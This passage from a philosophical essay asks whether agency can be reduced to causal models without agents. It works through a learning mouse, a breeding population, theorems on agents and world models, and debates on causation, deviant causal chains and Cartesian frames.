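The graph now has D → X → U for the last episode. Rule is the mechanism of D, and M(U) and M(X) both have arrows to Rule. These arrows seem to run backwards, from the way the mouse's choice affects the world to the choice itself, only because merging treats the cheese's earlier and later locations as one variable. At the lower level, the cheese's location in the first 20 episodes affects the rule, and its location in episode 21 affects whether the rule succeeds. Merging these locations is reasonable as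 long as they stay the same.

The table shows what happens when they don't:

| Episodes with the cheese mostly on the right | Mouse goes right in episode 21 | Equivalent in the merged graph |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 97% | no intervention |
| None | 3% | intervention on M(U) |
| All except the last | 97% | intervention on U alone |
| Only the first ten | 50% | none |

Moving the cheese only in the last episode doesn't change the mouse's choice, because the mouse has already settled on its rule. In the last row, the cheese moves halfway through the trials, and the two records are equally good on average. The merged graph has no intervention for moving the cheese in only half of the trials, so the abstraction doesn't support this query.

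Kenton and colleagues' two tests give the same result here as for the one-shot mouse. For example, if p is 0.5 in every episode, the mouse is equally likely to settle on either side, so moving the cheese makes no difference. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese its utility, although the lower-level model contains only chance events, two totals and a comparison.

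The result is still an approximation. The mouse in the original model always makes the best choice, while the learning mouse makes it with probability 0.70 after trying each side once, 0.97 after ten tries of each, and more than 0.9999 after fifty. Small differences are harder to learn. If q is 0.6, going right succeeds 55% of the time and going left 45%, and after ten tries of each the mouse goes right with probability only 0.67. The higher-level model is therefore more accurate for queries about large changes to the cheese than for queries about small ones.

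What the mouse records also matters. Suppose a second mouse sees where the cheese was at the end of each episode, and heads for the side where it has been more often. With p = 0.75 it behaves much like the first mouse. With p = 0.5 it still follows the cheese and so fails the second test, as a mouse acting from habit did. With p = 0.25 it keeps heading for the cheese and usually slides away from it. Both mice learn from experience, but the procedure finds a decision only in the mouse that records the results of its own choices.

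### A population that adapts

The same abstraction can come from a lower-level model in which no mouse learns anything. Suppose half of a large population inherits a habit of going right and the other half inherits a habit of going left. Mice pass on their habits, and they have offspring in proportion to the cheese they get.

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the ratio of right-goers to left-goers grows by a factor of 0.7/0.3 in each generation. After five generations it is about 69 to 1, so 99% of the mice go right. If the cheese had been on the left from the start, 99% would go left. If the cheese moves to the left only in the sixth generation, the mice in that generation still go right. On ice with p = 0.5, neither habit gives an advantage and the population stays evenly split.

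Merging the generations therefore produces the same arrows as merging the episodes did. The decision rule is now the proportion of mice with each habit. The procedure would label going left or right as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal, even though a mouse taken out of the population would go the same way all its life.

The merged graph doesn't show whether a mouse's behavior comes from tracking the results of its own actions or from natural selection. Abstractions normally leave out details that don't affect the queries they are built to answer. Because this detail is missing, an observer who finds a decision by experiment can't conclude that any one part of the system represents the consequences of its actions.

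### Does the lower level have to contain a model?

At the higher level, the mouse's choice depends on a model of the world. At the lower level, the learning mouse has two totals. These give an estimated result for each action, so they form a crude function from actions to outcomes, the kind of input Garrabrant's formula requires. But they don't separate the effect of the ice from that of the cheese. A 70% success rate for going right is equally consistent with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9 or with p = 0.9 and q = 0.75.

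The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that systems could behave intelligently by interacting with it, without internal representations. *General agents contain world models* starts from his view and argues against it. The learning mouse seems to support Brooks's view, because when something changes, it can relearn which choice works without having to know what changed.

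This is enough only if the change lasts and the mouse can survive the failures. The pilot, by contrast, stays on the ground the first time she hears that the needle is jammed, without needing failed flights to learn from. Her rule responds to a description of the change, which a rule based on two totals can't do. Theorems about systems that adapt this quickly show that their behavior must contain a good deal of information about the world.

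### Adapting to announced changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents that know what has changed and must choose without any practice in the new situation. Their theorem, which says that an observer can work out a causal model from such an agent's policies, applies under these conditions:

- The problem has one decision and one utility, and the observer knows the utility function.
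- The decision affects the utility directly but has no effect on the other variables that the utility depends on. A weather forecast, for example, doesn't change the weather.
- No single policy is best for every possible state of the environment. Otherwise the agent wouldn't need to know anything about it.
- The agent's regret is at most δ after every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it or adding 5 to it. A mixture picks one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities.

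The recovered model includes the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the utility. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ. Another theorem gives the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out policies with correspondingly small regret.

The proof involves finding the point where the agent is indifferent between two options, as the experimenter did with the doctor. Suppose a forecaster predicts "storm" or "calm" and scores 1 if she is right and 0 if wrong. She has no instruments and only hears which interventions take place. The air pressure is low one day in five. Storms occur on 90% of low-pressure days and 15% of other days, so 30% of all days are stormy. A barometer shows the pressure but has no effect on the weather.

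An observer who knows none of these numbers announces a lottery. With probability w, somebody will fix the barometer at "low"; otherwise, somebody will cause a storm by some imaginary means. Predicting calm is right with probability 0.7w, and predicting storm is right with probability 1 − 0.7w. As the observer raises w from 0 to 1, the forecaster switches from "storm" to "calm" where these probabilities are equal, at w = 1/1.4, or about 0.714.

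The observer can now work out the causal facts without looking at the weather. If the chance of a storm with the barometer fixed at "low" is s, the switch comes when (1 − s)w = 1/2. Since w was 0.714, s is 0.3. Fixing the barometer at "high" also gives 0.3, so the barometer doesn't affect storms. Similar lotteries in which somebody fixes the pressure give a storm chance of 0.9 for low pressure and 0.15 for high pressure, so pressure does affect storms.

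A forecaster who knew only that low readings go together with storms would fail this test. After somebody fixed the barometer at "low", she would predict a storm and be right 30% of the time, whereas predicting no storm would be right 70% of the time. Knowing the correlations is therefore not enough to keep regret low across all the interventions.

If the forecaster's regret can be as high as 0.05, she might switch anywhere between w = 0.68 and w = 0.75, and the observer can conclude only that s is between 0.26 and 0.33. The observer could not detect a cause that raised the chance of a storm by one percentage point from her predictions. Richens and Everitt therefore say the recovered graph may lack arrows for weak causes. They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables to see how its errors depend on the agent's regret.

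The theorems hold for "almost all" influence diagrams, which excludes some exact coincidences. In Richens and Everitt's example, one variable affects only how widely another varies, while the agent's expected utility depends only on the second variable's average. Changing the first variable gives the agent no reason to act differently, so the agent's choices can't reveal it. Such a coincidence has probability zero under a smooth distribution over the environment's parameters.

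The second condition is a bigger restriction for anyone interested in agents that act on the world. It excludes the mouse, whose choice affects its position and so its chance of getting cheese. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to such cases, because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Achieving many goals

*General agents contain world models* does cover agents that act on the world. It requires an agent to achieve many goals in an environment that stays the same, rather than to cope with many changes. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′ never changes.

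The agent takes an instruction and the history so far, and returns an action. An instruction can be a sequence of goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also offer a choice of sequences, such as repairing a machine step by step or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. An instruction's depth is the number of goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every instruction of depth at most n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

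The first theorem says that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every P, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 when n = 101 and at most 0.020 when n = 1,001. An agent that keeps to a failure rate of 0.9 on instructions of depth 1,001 must still get P right to within 0.061. So an agent needs accurate information about the world to do long tasks, even if it often fails at them.

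Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be 0.0047, almost five times P. An agent can do well on tasks of this length without knowing whether something happens once or five times in a thousand tries.

In the proof, the agent again has to choose between two options. Suppose a robot is on the mouse's ice, where choosing right leads to the right-hand square with probability 0.75. The robot has to return to the middle and choose right 20 times. It can succeed either by landing on the right at most r times or by landing there more than r times. The two options require different first moves, so the robot's first move shows which one it is pursuing.

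A perfect robot picks the likelier option. It lands on the right 14 times or fewer with probability 0.38, and 15 times or fewer with probability 0.59. So it aims for "more than r" up to r = 14 and for "at most r" from r = 15. An observer who sees the switch at 15 can infer that the probability of moving right is between about 0.72 and 0.77. More repetitions narrow this range. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which widens it. The argument uses only about n instructions of this kind for each probability, so the robot doesn't have to be good at every task of depth n.

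A second theorem shows that an observer cannot learn the size of any single P from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results. If such a robot goes right whenever it is told to be in the right-hand square after one move, the observer learns that going right works at least as well as going left, but the probability that it works could still be anything from 0 to 1. This fits the learning mouse, which needs to know only which of two choices is better. Brooks's view is therefore still tenable for some simple agents, but not for those that reliably carry out long sequences of steps.

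The paper also reports experiments on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. The conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

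These probabilities describe what each action leads to, but they contain less information than a causal model in Richens and Everitt's sense. Suppose sailing west leads to a low barometer reading and a storm in the same time step. A captain who wants to avoid or find storms needs to know how often this happens, but not whether the low reading causes the storm or the other way round. *General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to changes in the world requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanged one.

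Its theorem also assumed that the agent fully observes its environment. According to its title, the later paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) seeks a similar result for robust decisions under uncertainty.

### What "containing a model" amounts to

The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows, under strong assumptions, that the best controller can be a deterministic function of the system's state. The theorem is often said to prove that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but both of the newer papers dispute this reading. The function might be constant, like a thermostat that is always on, and it would be odd to call a constant function a model. The newer theorems are stronger because they show that an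 observer can calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices.

They still concern information, not how the agent works inside. An enormous table listing the right action for every instruction and history would satisfy the conditions. An observer could work out the probabilities from the table, but no entry would contain them. *General agents contain world models* says explicitly that its theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for example to plan.

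The difference matters for Wentworth's picture, where changing the model changes the action. Suppose somebody wants the robot to act as if the ice were less slippery than it is. If the robot stores a number for the ice and plans with it, she can change that number. If it follows a table, she has to rewrite every entry that the ice affects, and she must already know the new answers. Both robots have the same policy, so the theorem applies to both, but only the one that stores the number has a part that corresponds to the cloud.

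The observer recovers the true probabilities because the agent really succeeds. The investor whose broker deceived her doesn't succeed, so these theorems don't apply to her. In the 2025 paper's variant, the agent does well according to its own beliefs, and the procedure returns those beliefs instead of the true probabilities. But the variant assumes that the agent has beliefs in the form of a model.

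Both theorems also assume an agent from the start. Richens and Everitt use an influence diagram with a labelled decision and a labelled utility, and the later paper defines an agent as something that takes instructions and returns actions. The theorems therefore establish what must be true of anything that performs well enough, but not which arrangements of ordinary variables will perform that well, which is what a reduction needs to explain.

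### The missing theorem

Wentworth ends his post by asking for a theory that says which models without agents abstract into which models with agents, and which queries the abstraction supports. The learning mouse and the breeding population are two cases the theory should cover. In both, a situation repeats under the same mechanisms, something keeps a trace of how earlier choices turned out, and the trace affects later choices. One could conjecture that these features are the general condition for such an abstraction.

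These features are not sufficient for agency, and they may not be necessary. The door on a fatigued bracket has all of them, since it swings repeatedly on the same mounting and the load from each swing leaves a trace in the metal that changes how far the door opens in the next wind. The pilot, however, responds to a jammed needle that she has only heard about, and she may never have flown with one. Her lower-level model would have to include whatever turns a sentence about a needle into a new rule for launching, and unrolling earlier flights would not produce it.

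With a general theorem, we could determine from the equations of the lower-level model alone whether merging some of the variables produces a terminal edge that passes the checks that the door failed. The theorem would also give the size of the errors for each kind of intervention. We could answer these questions for the mouse with a binomial table because we already knew which variable to treat as the choice and which episodes to merge.

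## Judging whether the reduction is complete

Without Wentworth's missing theorem, researchers have to derive agents from non-agents case by case, so one of the four demands on a replacement for the decision node remains only partly satisfied. The table shows how well the strange loop, Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test and causal abstraction meet each demand.

| Demand | Strange loop | Adaptation test | Abstraction |
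|---|---|---|---|
| No labels in advance | met | met, though the modeller separates object-level variables from mechanisms | met |
| Predicts something an ordinary node would not | met, since the stake responds to the payout's equation | met | met for the queries that the map preserves |
| Decisions and goals as an output | not met, since Count also reads the model | met, with false positives such as the fatigued bracket | only together with the adaptation test |
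| Derivation from a model without agents | not met, since the modeller supplies the cloud | not met, since the modeller supplies the rule's response | met for the learning mouse and the breeding population |

The adaptation test and abstraction each supply what the other lacks. Abstraction turns 21 episodes on the ice into a graph with mechanisms, and the test then identifies the decision and the goal in that graph. Together they meet all four demands for the learning mouse. The result is a complete reduction of one very small agent, unless the demands or the materials are faulty. Most objections to the project allege such a fault, so working out more cases wouldn't answer them.

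### Circularity in the correctness theorem

Kenton and colleagues' correctness theorem compares the procedure's output with a game fixed beforehand, whose players maximise expected utility. The proof therefore seems to assume the agents that the procedure recovers.

The theorem assumes agents, but an experimenter can follow the procedure without knowing whether the system contains a decision. She changes mechanisms, cuts variables off from their parents and records which distributions change. Like a calibration, the theorem checks the procedure on systems whose agents are already known, but the procedure would give the same results without that knowledge.

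A method for detecting decisions has to be tested on systems without decisions, as well as on systems known to contain them, to show whether it wrongly identifies other things as decisions. Kenton and colleagues skip this test by assuming that only decisions have incoming terminal edges.

Their verbal definition, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, looks more circular, because only agents have policies and actions. But replacing "policy" with "a variable's mechanism" and "actions" with "that variable's values" doesn't change the tests for terminal edges. The experimenter also has to make sure the mouse knows about each change, which repeated trials achieve without any theory of what mice know.

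The pilot is harder to describe in neutral terms. She responds to a sentence about a needle, so the experimenter has to say something she understands. Nobody has yet explained understanding in purely causal terms, and an explanation might need to mention agents.

### Whether causation already involves agents

All three accounts build agents out of causal relations. This would be circular if causal relations were themselves partly made of agency, and some philosophers have said something close to that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes their starting point as roughly the idea that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way is a way of changing E. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued that our notions of cause and effect depend essentially on our ability to intervene as agents. They held that being a cause is a matter of being useful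 to an agent as a means, much as, on one common theory of colour, being red is a matter of looking red to normal observers. If they are right, the arrow from Tank to Mission already involves somebody who could fill the tank, so we can't build a pilot out of such arrows without using an agent.

The philosopher James Woodward avoids this by replacing manipulation with intervention, which needn't involve a person's choice. For example, a coin toss that assigns patients to treatments is close to an intervention. *How do causes depend on us?* (Ismael 2015) quotes a passage in which Woodward says that the causal features of a manipulation matter, not the fact that a human being carries it out. He can't define an intervention without using causal terms, so he doesn't reduce causation. But a reduction of agency can use causal terms as long as they don't mention agents.

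Price is also less opposed to the reduction than his theory suggests. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) separates three projects: saying what a world must contain for there to be causation in it, analysing the concept of causation, and explaining how creatures like us came to have the concept. He concedes that the first would be circular, because agency is a causal notion, and compares it to making bricks from a special kind of brick. He prefers the third. Even if he is right that children learn about causes by doing one thing and thereby achieving another, we can still explain agents by causes, just as a physiologist can explain how arms lift weights even if people learn the word "heavy" by lifting things.

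Price's more serious challenge concerns the direction of the arrows. He imagines creatures in a part of the universe where physical processes run backwards compared with ours. They would remember what we call the future and think causation runs from our future to our past. If their view is as good as ours, the direction of an arrow seems to depend on the observer.

Ismael distinguishes several ways the concept of cause could depend on us. The truth of "the shop is nearby" depends on where the speaker is. If "cause" worked like "nearby", every causal graph would contain a hidden reference to an agent, and explaining one agent would always require another. A concept can also depend on us more weakly, if its truth conditions don't involve agents but facts about us explain why we use it instead of its mirror image. Ismael argues that Price's examples support only this weaker dependence. On her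 reading, the reversed creatures are talking about a different relation, and the arrow from Tank to Mission doesn't require an agent.

A later exchange between the two is about our sense that we can affect the future but not the past. Ismael traces this sense to our being part of the world we represent, so that our knowledge has effects on it. Price replies in *The practical arrow* that referring to oneself doesn't turn an observer into an agent, and he thinks Ismael takes the agency for granted without saying so. He borrows the angels from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire* and imagines several Berliners, each with an angel on her shoulder. Each angel predicts what its Berliner will do, and the predictions sometimes change her behaviour and so make themselves false. Price then imagines a mind related to its own body in the same way. It makes predictions about itself that affect what it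 predicts, but it has no preferences and makes no choices.

This confirms that a strange loop isn't enough for agency. The adaptation test handles the angels better. Suppose a Berliner usually turns left, and her angel predicts "left". If she starts turning right more often, the angel predicts "right", so its prediction responds to a change in her mechanism. To check whether this edge is terminal, somebody stops the predictions from affecting her. The angel's predictions still follow her habits, so the edge isn't terminal and the procedure labels the prediction a chance variable. If the angel instead wanted a reward for accuracy, it would start predicting wrongly when somebody switched to rewarding errors, and the procedure would find a decision.

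Price's real disagreement with Ismael is over why we can't affect the past, which he thinks she hasn't explained. A craving for doughnuts may be evidence of a Berlin childhood, but nobody can acquire such a childhood by choosing a doughnut, because choosing a doughnut for that reason breaks the correlation. According to Price, choosing breaks correlations with earlier events rather than later ones because agents deliberate before they act. For the learning mouse, we can derive this order of deliberation and action from the lower-level model, where the early results affect the rule and the rule affects the last choice. This derivation will satisfy only those who accept Ismael's view that the direction of the arrows doesn't depend on us.

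### Explanation or attribution

An abstraction preserves the answers to certain queries, and somebody has to choose the queries. So the mouse may be an agent only in the sense that someone finds it useful to describe it as one. Dennett defends a similar view about minds. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting it by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, he thinks it is appropriate to attribute mental states when doing so gives successful predictions, while many other philosophers also require the right internal states.

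Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, applies Dennett's idea to whole fields of research. One example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. If researchers cut that route, the mould soon finds the second-best one. A control theorist models the mould as a network of tubes in which feedback keeps the amount of protoplasm near a target. A developmental biologist sees regions of the cell pursuing goals together, and a computer scientist sees an optimisation algorithm. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that the mould is an agent, because it lacks memory and any representation of a goal. Hallgren treats these descriptions as different ways of compressing the same behaviour, each chosen for its predictive power, and denies that they amount to the "discovery of inherent properties".

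Hallgren is right that researchers choose their descriptions, but those descriptions don't determine the results of experiments. Suppose an experimenter delivers the same food to every part of the mould, however its tubes run, and then varies the amount. If the tubes rearrange as before, the mould is responding to food whether or not its tubes affect the supply, and the adaptation test finds no decision. All four specialists would have to accept that result, whatever they call the mould. Hallgren also reports that the fields predict different behaviour. For example, the cognitive scientist expects only reactions to local conditions, while the biologist expects the mould to cope with new disturbances in ways that simple feedback can't explain.

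Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people attribute goals very freely, even to animated shapes. A viewer may say that one shape is chasing another, but if someone edits the film so that the second shape goes the other way, the first still follows its old path. The attribution helps the viewer describe the original film but fails when the second shape's path changes. By contrast, the learning mouse goes the other way when the cheese has been on the left throughout. An observer decides whether to ask about such changes, but the mouse's behavior determines the answer.

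### The disappearing agent

When someone picks up a cup, we can name at least three causes. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, lists the person, her wanting the cup, and the firing of neurons in her motor cortex. The standard theory in the philosophy of action holds that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as her wanting the cup, cause it in the right way. Critics object that the theory describes a series of events in which nobody does anything.

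David Velleman's 1992 version of the objection starts from people who disown their motives. If a spiteful wish can make someone speak even though she disowns it, then wishes of this kind don't "add up to the agent's being involved". Velleman looked for a motive that nobody could disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that no desire could be the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide as agents do. He also held that a person with disowned motives is still acting, though in a defective way, so she is less involved in the action but still involved.

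Wallace, in *Agency*, thinks defenders of the standard theory have underestimated the problem. They explain what exercising agency is, but not how the agent herself is related to it. She doesn't seem to be identical to a set of mental states. But if she contributes something beyond them, the theory has left out a cause. Wallace answers that two things can be distinct without being wholly separate. A ballet isn't identical to a group of dancers moving in certain ways, but it isn't an extra thing on the stage either. In the same way, mental events constitute an agent when they are arranged in the right way.

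Himmelreich examines the assumption that agents and mental events cannot both be the cause. Philosophers of mind have the same dispute about minds and brains, and some deny that causes at different levels exclude each other. Himmelreich suggests we could say the same about agents, although he reports that some readers found the talk of levels unmotivated.

Causal abstraction makes the talk of levels precise. In the merged graph of the breeding population, a decision rule causes the choice. In the detailed graph, each mouse's inherited habit causes its turn. Setting the rule to "left" corresponds to giving every mouse the habit of going left, and both interventions have the same result. The rule and the habits are therefore both causes, and neither makes the other redundant. If the two interventions had different results, the critics would be right that the higher-level cause was only a way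 of speaking.

This doesn't answer Velleman's concern about disowned motives. A mouse with two totals can't disown a motive. If a smoker wishes she didn't want to smoke, the adaptation test might find a decision aimed at nicotine, but it wouldn't represent her attitude to that aim. Explaining that attitude would require a model of how she evaluates her own motives, and none of the worked reductions contains one.

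### Deviant causal chains

The standard theory requires mental states to cause an action "in the right way" because they can also cause the intended movement without the person making it intentionally. In an example by the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber holding another man on a rope intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the weight and danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's mental states caused exactly the movement he intended, but he didn't do it intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could say what the right kind of causation is without mentioning agency.

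Comparing two climbers tests whether adaptation is what the reduction is missing. Each holds another man on a rope. The first is unnerved by the thought of getting rid of the man's weight, so his hand opens whenever he sees a way to do it. The second is ruthless and stays calm. In the second row of the table, a strange device on the rope releases the man when the climber grips tightly.

| When the weight goes | Calm climber | Unnerved climber |
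|---|---|---|
| Only if he loosens his grip | loosens | loosens |
| Only if he grips tightly | grips | loosens |
| Never | grips | grips |
| Whatever he does | grips | grips |

The unnerved climber passes both of Kenton and colleagues' tests, so their procedure labels his grip a decision. His grip changes when loosening it stops having any effect, and the weight has no children in the graph. The second test requires the response to stop when his grip makes no difference, and it does, because he then holds on whether the weight goes or stays. His grip follows the same pattern as the variable that took action 1 only when its action made no difference, and no utility over grips and outcomes explains that pattern.

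The mistake shows up in the second row, where the calm climber does whatever gets rid of the weight, while the unnerved climber opens his hand even when this keeps the other man on the rope. A similar reversal exposed the fatigued bracket. To exclude deviant chains, an experimenter therefore has to reverse the effects of the action as well as remove them. A climber with an odder kind of panic could still pass if it made him tighten his grip whenever tightening would get rid of the weight. But the more reversals his hand responded to correctly, the less reason there would be to deny that he controlled it.

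Wallace similarly explains deviance as insensitivity to the rest of the person's mind. Fear opens the climber's hand regardless of most of what he believes and wants. Wallace's other example is someone with a compulsion to check that the gas stove is off. He checks whether or not he approves of checking, but what he cares about still affects how he checks, since he takes care not to drop a hot pan on the cat. If he would still check after hearing that the gas company had cut off the supply, the adaptation test would find no decision about whether to check, though it could still find one about how to check.

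Other deviant chains go wrong after the action. In an example by Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him for the inheritance accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. If the graph includes the drive, the procedure labels driving a decision and the collision a chance variable, because the inheritance doesn't change how the collision depends on the driving. If the graph leaves out the drive, the collision responds to the inheritance and looks like a decision. Even the fuller graph doesn't show whether he killed his uncle intentionally, because that depends on whether events followed his plan on this occasion, and the procedure classifies variables by how they behave across many occasions.

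### The case for keeping a primitive

Some theories assume free choice from the beginning. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from a set A of acts, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that gives the outcome of each pair. We can write a Cartesian frame as a table, with a row for each act and a column for each state. In their example, a driver chooses a route, and the numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

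| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the driver discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, the frame gains a row. Garrabrant and colleagues compare frames using pairs of functions called morphisms. One function maps the first agent's acts to the second agent's acts, and the other maps the second environment's states back to the first's, so that the outcomes agree. There is a morphism from the smaller frame to the larger one, because the driver can still do everything she could before. There is none in the other direction, because no outcome in the smaller frame is worth 6.

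The same mathematics describes how the members of a group combine into one agent, or how a person who makes a commitment becomes an agent with fewer options. These questions are hard to ask in the reductive accounts, where describing even a single agent takes a lot of work. But nothing in a frame explains why the rows are choices. If we swap the rows and columns of the driver's table, we get another valid frame, in which the weather is the agent and the driver is its environment. This isn't an error in the theory, because Garrabrant and colleagues treat each frame as one way of dividing the world into agent and environment. Still, we need some other theory to establish that the driver chooses and the weather doesn't.

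Another argument comes from how people deliberate. Jack can go to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. When we evaluate options, we consider their effects and ignore what would have caused us to choose them. Schwarz concludes in *The Mystery of Agency* that we treat options as interventions without causes, even though real choices have causes.

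Schwarz explains this habit by designing a robot whose options are primitive commands. One command, X2, normally raises the robot's left arm, but presses it against a wall if one is in the way. The robot's database records what tends to follow each command under various conditions, but not what causes the robot to choose that command. Otherwise the robot might choose X2 because it preferred the past that would have led to X2. Schwarz suspects that evolution designed us in roughly this way. He accepts that uncaused options are a fiction, since the robot's choice is an electrical event. But he thinks the only correct alternative may be to represent agents as physical systems, which would make them much harder to reason about.

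The strange loop already allows for uncaused options, because the investor compares stakes without using the equation for her own stake. The modeller keeps that equation, which gives the cause of her stake. Schwarz's argument therefore supports a primitive in the model an agent uses to decide, but not in the model someone else uses to describe the agent.

### Three meanings of "reduction"

People who ask whether agency is reducible may have any of three claims in mind:

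- Agents are made only of things that are not agents.
- Someone could predict what agents do without using the concept of an agent.
- Someone could define "agent" without using that concept.

These claims are independent. Suppose immaterial souls without parts made people's choices. A soul could still change its policy when its actions had different effects, so Kenton and colleagues' definition would apply to it, and a statistician could predict its choices from past records. Only the claim about what agents are made of would be false. Conversely, Wallace discusses the possibility that causation by agents is basic among our concepts but not in the world. No definition would then succeed, although agents would still consist entirely of other things.

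The worked reductions show that a simple agent can be made of non-agents. They don't prove this for people, and the evidence there comes mainly from biology and physics. The disappearing-agent objection is aimed at this claim. Wallace counts his own view as reductive because it explains agents in terms of more basic things, though it doesn't identify agents with those things. Someone who uses Cartesian frames can also accept that agents are made of non-agents, since choosing a primitive for a theory doesn't commit her to a primitive in the world.

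We can predict what the learning mouse will do without using the concept of an agent, since its detailed graph gives the 97% chance of going right and labels nothing as a decision. Nobody could do this calculation for a pilot, but that is not evidence against the claim about composition, because nobody can predict a storm molecule by molecule either, even though it is made of molecules.

The claim about definition is the least secure. Kenton and colleagues' tests use only interventions, but they give false positives for the fatigued bracket and the unnerved climber. Requiring the right response to a reversal removes both, though nobody has proved that it removes every false positive. A definition doesn't have to preserve everything in the ordinary concept. Ismael recalls first thinking of aspirin as pills that cure headaches, and later learning to identify it by its chemical composition,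 which picks out roughly the same pills. The adaptation test, however, also counts a breeding population of mice as an agent, so anyone who adopts it as a definition has to argue that our ordinary use of "agent" is too narrow.
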